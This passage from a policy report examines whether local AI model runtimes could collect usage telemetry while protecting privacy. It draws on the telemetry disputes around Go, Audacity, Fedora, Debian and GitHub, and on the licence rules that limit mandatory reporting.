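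A relay can hide a user's network address from the organisation collecting the reports. The user's program encrypts its report so that only the collector can read it, then sends it through a server run by a different organisation, which forwards the report without the address. An internet standard called Oblivious HTTP describes this arrangement. The protection fails if the two organisations work together or if a court orders both to keep records. The relay also doesn't disguise rare hardware. To do that, reports would have to give broad ranges instead of exact figures.

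Deleting reports early limits how many a thief can take. A collector that receives 100,000 reports a day holds 73 million if it keeps them for two years, but 700,000 if it keeps them for a week. However, a court can order the collector to stop deleting reports, as happened to OpenAI, and only data that the software never sent is safe from such an order.

If a runtime is open-source, it is harder to expand data collection secretly, because one person who spots a new field can warn everyone else. The steering committee of NixOS, a Linux distribution, wants users not to have to read code at all. In *Update On Telemetry*, it asks volunteers to record whether each program contacts its makers and how they process the data. Neither open code nor these records show what happens on the collector's server.

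An independent collector, such as a university, would have less commercial reason to find new uses for the data. It would still face hackers and subpoenas, possibly with less money to resist them. If it published everything it gathered, users could compare the public record with what their own machines had sent, and hackers would have little left to steal. But published data can't be reliably deleted, and anyone could search it for rare machines. Publication is therefore suitable for software versions and counts of well-known models, but would be reckless for users' text.

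A channel with all these protections would pose little risk to most users if it sent only a weekly count for each well-known model. But a future owner or government could still expand what it collects, and nervous users might censor themselves. Reporting topics is riskier because the software has to sort every prompt, and no design can make sharing full text as private as keeping it on the user's device. Anyone hiding from a hostile government has good reason to refuse even the weekly count.

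### Other people's privacy and safety

People other than the user also have privacy to protect. If a pupil uses an image model to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate loses control over her own likeness, and the privacy of the pupil's computer helps hide who did it. Her interest is at least as serious as the pupil's. But offenders can turn off a runtime's telemetry, so it would take some privacy from other users and do little for her. Incident reports from hosts and surveys of victims would probably help more, without collecting anything from home computers.

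A lack of usage data could also harm people who value local models, because governments that can't tell how open-weight models are used may restrict their release. NTIA advised against restrictions in 2024 but left the option open because there was so little evidence. Lee and colleagues found that some members of r/LocalLLaMA expected restrictions to backfire by pushing people from trusted hubs to torrents and other less secure sources. That would make users less safe and leave governments knowing even less about how the models are used. A modest amount of reporting might be worth accepting to avoid these outcomes.

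This argument depends on whether usage figures would change a government's mind. Totals showing that people mostly use a model for programming and stories could help show that open release benefits many people, but they wouldn't reassure an official who fears that a handful of users could attack a power grid. The figures could even lead to restrictions, for example if they showed that millions of machines were running versions with the safeguards removed.

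## Why do open-source communities resist, and what have they accepted?

Even with every available privacy protection, a reporting channel would still need the cooperation of the people who write, package and use open-source software. They resist for two main reasons. Some distrust whoever would collect the data. Some believe that anyone may run free software for any purpose without asking or telling anybody, so even a trustworthy collector has no claim to a report. They can act on these objections because open-source licences let anyone delete the reporting code and share the result. Encryption and added noise can reduce some of the distrust, but they don't address the belief that no report is owed or prevent people from removing the code.

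### The Go proposal

The best-documented dispute concerns Go, a programming language developed mainly at Google. In February 2023 Cox (2023), in *Go and telemetry*, invited Go's developers to discuss adding telemetry to the tools that programmers use to write and build Go programs. Russ Cox was the language's technical lead, and had tried to design a system so restrained that users would accept it being on by default. According to *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, it would work like this:

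1. The Go team would decide in a public process which events to count, such as how often people use a particular command.
2. Each installation would count those events on the user's own machine. About five times a year it would download the current list of approved counters from a tamper-evident public log, which would make it very hard for Google to send one user a different list.
3. Occasionally, on average less than once a year, an installation would upload its totals for one week. The report would contain no ID for the user or machine and no record of the order of events, and the server would not store the sender's internet address.
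4. Google would publish all the raw reports along with charts, so that it knew nothing from them that outsiders didn't.

The discussion drew 506 comments in less than three days before Cox locked it. Few of the objections were to the engineering. One participant wrote that what they did on their computer was none of the Go team's business until they chose to make it so, however useful, legal or well designed the system was. Another called the design sound but pointed out that people who cared less about privacy could later change the list of counters. If the tools never contact a server, users don't have to keep checking what the current policy allows. Others distrusted Google, including someone who had avoided Go for years for that reason.

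A longer comment in *telemetry in the Go toolchain* complained that Cox had offered a technical answer to a question of social trust. The commenter argued that blog posts by one person, however respected, could not establish that collection by default was acceptable, and wanted privacy experts and a broader range of developers to agree first. On the mailing list, the developer Jan Mercl agreed with most of Cox's first post and liked the approach, but called opt-out "a non-starter".

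Some participants suggested compromises, such as a reminder for people who had not yet chosen, or consent that expired on a set date. On 26 February Cox announced that the plan was now some form of opt-in.

### What Go learned from volunteers

The Go team accepted the new design in April 2023 and released it that October in gopls, a program that helps code editors understand Go. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that around 100 users turned on uploading, almost none of them on Windows. The team then added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, a code editor, and showed it to 5% of the extension's users. By September 2024 about 1,800 people were taking part each week.

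If those 1,800 were a random sample, the margin of error at 99% confidence would be about three percentage points, compared with 13 points for the first 100 and one point for the 16,000 Cox had wanted. At the same rate, prompting all the extension's users instead of 5% would give 36,000 participants, although that is probably too high because the team had also prompted everyone on an experimental version. Opt-in collection can therefore produce enough reports, at least for a popular tool with a visible prompt. The sample wasn't representative, because VS Code users were noticeably overrepresented compared with Go's developer survey, and the team planned to extend the prompt to other editors.

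The most useful reports were about bugs. The developers of gopls had added checks for conditions they thought could never occur, and learned from volunteers' reports that many of them did. Many were real faults, such as missing cross-references, that might mildly annoy users but not enough for them to complain. A skewed sample matters little for finding bugs, since one volunteer's report can reveal a fault that affects many others. It matters more for estimating what share of people use an AI model for medical advice, so Go's success with bugs is little evidence that volunteer reports would work for that purpose.

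Go still follows the opt-in rule. According to Go's documentation, the data stays on the user's computer unless the user chooses to upload it. The scheme now covers Delve, a debugger, as well. The source code for the gopls prompt sets a sampling rate of 1% of users and a one-week wait before asking, so that people can look at what their own machine has recorded. Go's public site still had charts for the week of 5 to 11 November 2026, three years after the first release.

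Microsoft made a different choice for its own build of Go. *Microsoft build of Go Telemetry* (Adams, 2025) announced that from version 1.25 this build would report to Microsoft unless the user turned reporting off. Go's licence permits this, since it lets distributors add telemetry as well as remove it. A reader who wanted only the official build asked how to check which one they had, and a Microsoft employee recommended the official build to anyone who didn't need Microsoft's.

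### Opt-in was not enough for Audacity

Go's users mostly wanted telemetry to be opt-in, but users of Audacity, a free audio editor, revolted in 2021 against a plan for opt-in telemetry. On 3 May the project announced that it had joined Muse Group, a music-software company officially launched a week earlier. Less than 24 hours later, a developer proposed code that would send usage data through Google and the Russian search company Yandex, according to Hackaday's *telemetry debate rocks audacity community in open source dustup* (2021). Only a later amendment explained that the telemetry would be opt-in and left out of the versions that Linux distributions package.

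Within five days the proposal had over 3,300 downvotes and more than 1,000 comments from nearly 400 people, according to Amolith's *Audacity and the telemetry pull request*. Muse dropped the plan that month. Martin Keary, the project's new leader, said the company had wrongly assumed that opt-in would settle the privacy concerns, according to BetaNews' *Audacity bows to public pressure and says it will NOT collect telemetry* (2021). Keary had helped introduce similar telemetry in MuseScore, a program for writing sheet music, in 2019. That team had explained its plans before adding any code, which Keary thought had led to much less suspicion. MuseScore's users were also not adjusting to a new owner at the time, so the early explanation may not be the only reason.

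In July 2021 Audacity published a privacy notice that mentioned collecting data for law enforcement. Headline writers called the program spyware, and critics started a fork (a separate project built from a copy of the code) that promised no telemetry. The data turned out to be an internet address, the operating system's version and the type of processor. Corbet (2021), in *Another misstep for Audacity*, judged the reality far less bad than the reaction suggested, and attributed much of the trouble to earlier mistakes that had made users distrust Muse, Audacity's owner.

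The company behind Audacity now measures much of what it wanted to know. According to the app's *About the Privacy Notice*, last updated in February 2025, the app asks users for permission to create a random ID, which the company uses to count active users and see how many return. The company stores the IDs on its own servers in the Netherlands. Update checks, which are on by default, give the company rough counts by country and operating system.

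### Fedora, Debian and GitHub

Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, went through much the same change as Go. In 2023 developers proposed collecting metrics from its desktop edition by default. Michael Catanzaro (2023) stressed that the server software was open source too, so suspicious users could redirect the reports to their own server and read them. He also argued that opt-in metrics would be of little use, because few people would join and those who did would be atypical. Another participant, quoted in Zatloukal (2023), replied that few would join because Linux users care about their privacy.

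Opt-out data is more complete partly because it includes people who would say no if asked. The main disagreement is over including these people, which statisticians see as an advantage and objectors see as the problem.

The developers withdrew the proposal and returned in July 2024 with an opt-in version for Fedora 42 (Brockmeier, 2024). In *Opt-In Metrics for Fedora Workstation*, Day and Catanzaro promised a clear on/off question during setup, a way to view the data collected on the machine, and the option to remove the reporting software. Fedora's elected steering committee accepted the change, according to the ticket of the same title opened by amoloney.

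Debian, another Linux distribution, has run a voluntary survey of installed software for more than two decades. The installer asks whether to take part in the "popularity contest", and the default answer is no. Machines that take part send a weekly list of their installed packages and roughly which ones they have used recently. Debian publishes the totals and uses them to help decide which packages belong on its first installation disc. During the Audacity dispute, a commenter on Hackaday cited this as a polite way to ask and recalled no objections to it. One person's memory is weak evidence, but a full list of a machine's software can reveal more about its owner than Go's weekly counters would have, so users seem to have cared more about who was asking, and how, than about how much was collected.

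GitHub took the opposite course in April 2026, when it turned on telemetry by default in its command-line tool, which programmers use to work with the site by typing commands. GitHub wants to know which commands and options people use. The reports are pseudonymous, with a code in place of a name. Users can turn reporting off with a single setting, or use a logging mode to see what each command would report without sending it. Most of the tool's commands contact GitHub's servers anyway, so the company already knew a good deal about what its users were doing. The developer of a local AI runtime doesn't have that kind of contact with its users. It's also unclear whether GitHub's users accept the change or haven't noticed it.

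No single design feature explains these outcomes. Go and Fedora were unusually open but still had to give up collecting data by default. Audacity's proposal was opt-in but still failed, because it came without warning from an unfamiliar owner and involved two outside companies. The schemes that lasted, in Go and Debian, were run by collectors that users already relied on, and that asked before sending anything and published the results. These cases are well-known disputes, though, and projects that added telemetry without controversy are less likely to become examples.

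### Why a licence can't easily require reports

If too few users volunteer reports, a developer might try to make reporting a condition of using the software. Free-software rules leave almost no room for this. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users' rights over software, says the freedom to run a program includes the freedom not to tell its developer or anyone else about it.

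The FSF applied this principle to Apple in 1999. The first Apple Public Source License required anyone who released a modified version of the code, or used one for anything beyond research and development, to notify Apple. The FSF objected to the central control this gave one company, to a duty to publish private changes, and to Apple's power to revoke the licence. Apple later dropped the notification rule, and in 2003 the FSF accepted version 2.0 as a free licence.

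Debian's volunteers use two thought experiments to judge licences. In the "desert island" test, a castaway with a solar-powered computer must be able to modify the software and share it with friends on the island. The castaway can't send messages off the island, so a licence that requires one fails. In the "dissident" test, someone under a totalitarian government must be able to share a modified program without revealing to the authorities who they are, or even that they have the program. A duty to report to a distant server would fail both tests. The tests are informal guides, but a runtime that failed them could have trouble getting into Debian's main collection.

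None of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains, mentions reporting, and the OSI approved Apple's licence in 1999 despite the notification rule. But the Definition requires licences to allow modified versions, so users may remove reporting code, and it forbids restrictions on what people use the software for.

Developers of open-weight models are free to write licences that don't meet these standards, and some do. Meta's Llama licences require any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to request separate permission. This rule brings a few very large companies to Meta's attention but doesn't show how everyone else uses the model. A developer that chooses a standard licence has less freedom. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight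 Foundation Models*, explain that the Apache 2.0 licence grants such broad rights that it overrides any usage policy published with it. They also doubt that copyright covers model weights, in which case a licence based on copyright would have little force.

### What happens to restrictions on use

Existing restrictions on model use give some idea of how a reporting clause would fare. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that about 61% had permissive open-source licences, while only 21% came with an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the models' pages nor their licences refer to it, so someone could easily download Qwen without ever learning that the policy exists.

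McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, looked at 1.7 million models on the same hub. Almost 650,000 of the models had a licence, and 12.1% of those had one that restricts users' behaviour, for example by banning harassment or disinformation. The researchers, who run a website that generates such licences, consider the tools for checking compliance "severely lacking". Software that scans public code can find where someone has used a licensed program, but not what they are using it for. The researchers suggest a public forum for reporting violations, and hope that fingerprints and watermarks will eventually help.

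Restrictions on use often disappear when someone re-uploads a modified model, as Tse and colleagues noted. Sometimes the developer drops them. DeepSeek released V3 with such restrictions but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. A clause requiring users to report would be at least as likely to be lost or dropped, and a developer could not tell who had ignored it, because it would also receive no reports if nobody were using the model.

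### Removing the code

Users who object to telemetry can delete it instead of arguing about licences. This takes only a small patch, which a packager can apply to each new release. Keary confirmed that anyone building Audacity from source could leave out its error reports and update checks, according to ZDNet's *Audacity reverses course on plans to add opt-in telemetry after outcry*. A full fork is harder, because its maintainers have to keep up with every later improvement to the original. Hackaday expected a fork of Audacity to attract too few users to matter.

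Packagers decide for many users at once whether to keep a program's telemetry. The NixOS steering committee leaves the decision to each package's maintainer but prefers a setting that turns telemetry off over a patch that removes it permanently. Suppose a runtime has a million installations, 40% of them from distributions that strip out the reporting code. If 5% of the remaining users opted in, the collector would receive reports from 30,000 machines, which is plenty, but it would learn nothing about the 400,000 installations without the code, which would mostly belong to Linux users. If a local AI runtime such as llama.cpp added telemetry, the maker of each desktop app built on it could also choose to keep the reporting code, remove it or redirect the reports to itself.

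### What local-model users and the open letters say

There is little evidence on how people who run models locally feel about telemetry. Ollama's critics were reacting to unexpected network traffic, not to a published proposal. The r/LocalLLaMA member who resented enriching an American company was talking about personal data, which is much more than a weekly count. Jan and vLLM already have telemetry, but that doesn't show how many of their users approve of it. Telemetry for local models would probably meet more resistance than Go's did, because privacy is a main reason for running a model locally and is rarely the reason for choosing a programming language.

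The open letters of summer 2026 don't fill this gap. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, 235 companies argued that open weights let a broad community examine models and find their weaknesses. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limits on such models. Three days later, Anthropic published a position that opposes a blanket ban but calls for safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 28 July, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

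None of these is about telemetry. Microsoft organised the first letter and NVIDIA signed it, and both companies collect telemetry by default in some of their open-source tools. Someone could oppose limits on releasing models but support voluntary reporting, perhaps hoping that better evidence would make limits less likely.

### The maintainers' reply

Maintainers answer that refusing to collect data has drawbacks too. Without data, they hear mainly from people who file bug reports, join discussions and complain, and they risk designing the software for those people. In *Should OSS Projects Have Telemetry?*, Rickard, a former maintainer of several large projects, writes that maintainers without telemetry can't tell how many people use a tool or whether the last release broke it. Rickard also suggests that opponents of telemetry may be a vocal minority.

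The gopls bugs support the first part of this argument, because users had put up with them without reporting them. But opt-in telemetry replaces one self-selected group with another. Go's figures, for example, skewed towards VS Code users. Surveys and tests with invited users can also reach people who don't report problems, though they wouldn't have caught most of the gopls bugs. The argument is also about improving software. A user who shares crash data can expect fewer crashes in return, but gets nothing so direct for helping a regulator learn which models are popular.

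### What a runtime would need

Judging by these cases, a runtime's maintainers would have the best chance of acceptance if they described the plan publicly before writing any code, kept reporting off until the user agreed, and let users see a few weeks of their own reports before deciding. The desktop app would have to ask for consent, since an engine such as llama.cpp often runs out of the user's sight. The reports should also help the people who send them, for example by showing which quantised versions crash on which graphics cards.

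Projects should give users one switch for crash reports and another for model counts that go to researchers or governments. A project that collected crash reports and later passed model counts from the same channel to a regulator would be doing what the commenter in the Go discussion feared. Fewer people would turn on the second switch, but with a single switch the project could lose its crash reports as well.

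Someone would also have to run the server for years, defend each new field in public, filter out fake reports and meet the legal requirements for consent. Google paid staff to do this for Go, but many open-source runtimes have small teams with little spare time. A model's developer has the money but also has a stake in how popular its model appears, and a company that makes a runtime may want the data for its own business.

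A software foundation seems the most plausible host. vLLM already belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which has staff, lawyers and several competing companies as members. Because those members sell AI products, the foundation would still need to publish the data and give users a say over what it collects. A government could help pay for the server, but if it also received the individual reports, the channel would fail the dissident test in spirit, even with voluntary participation.
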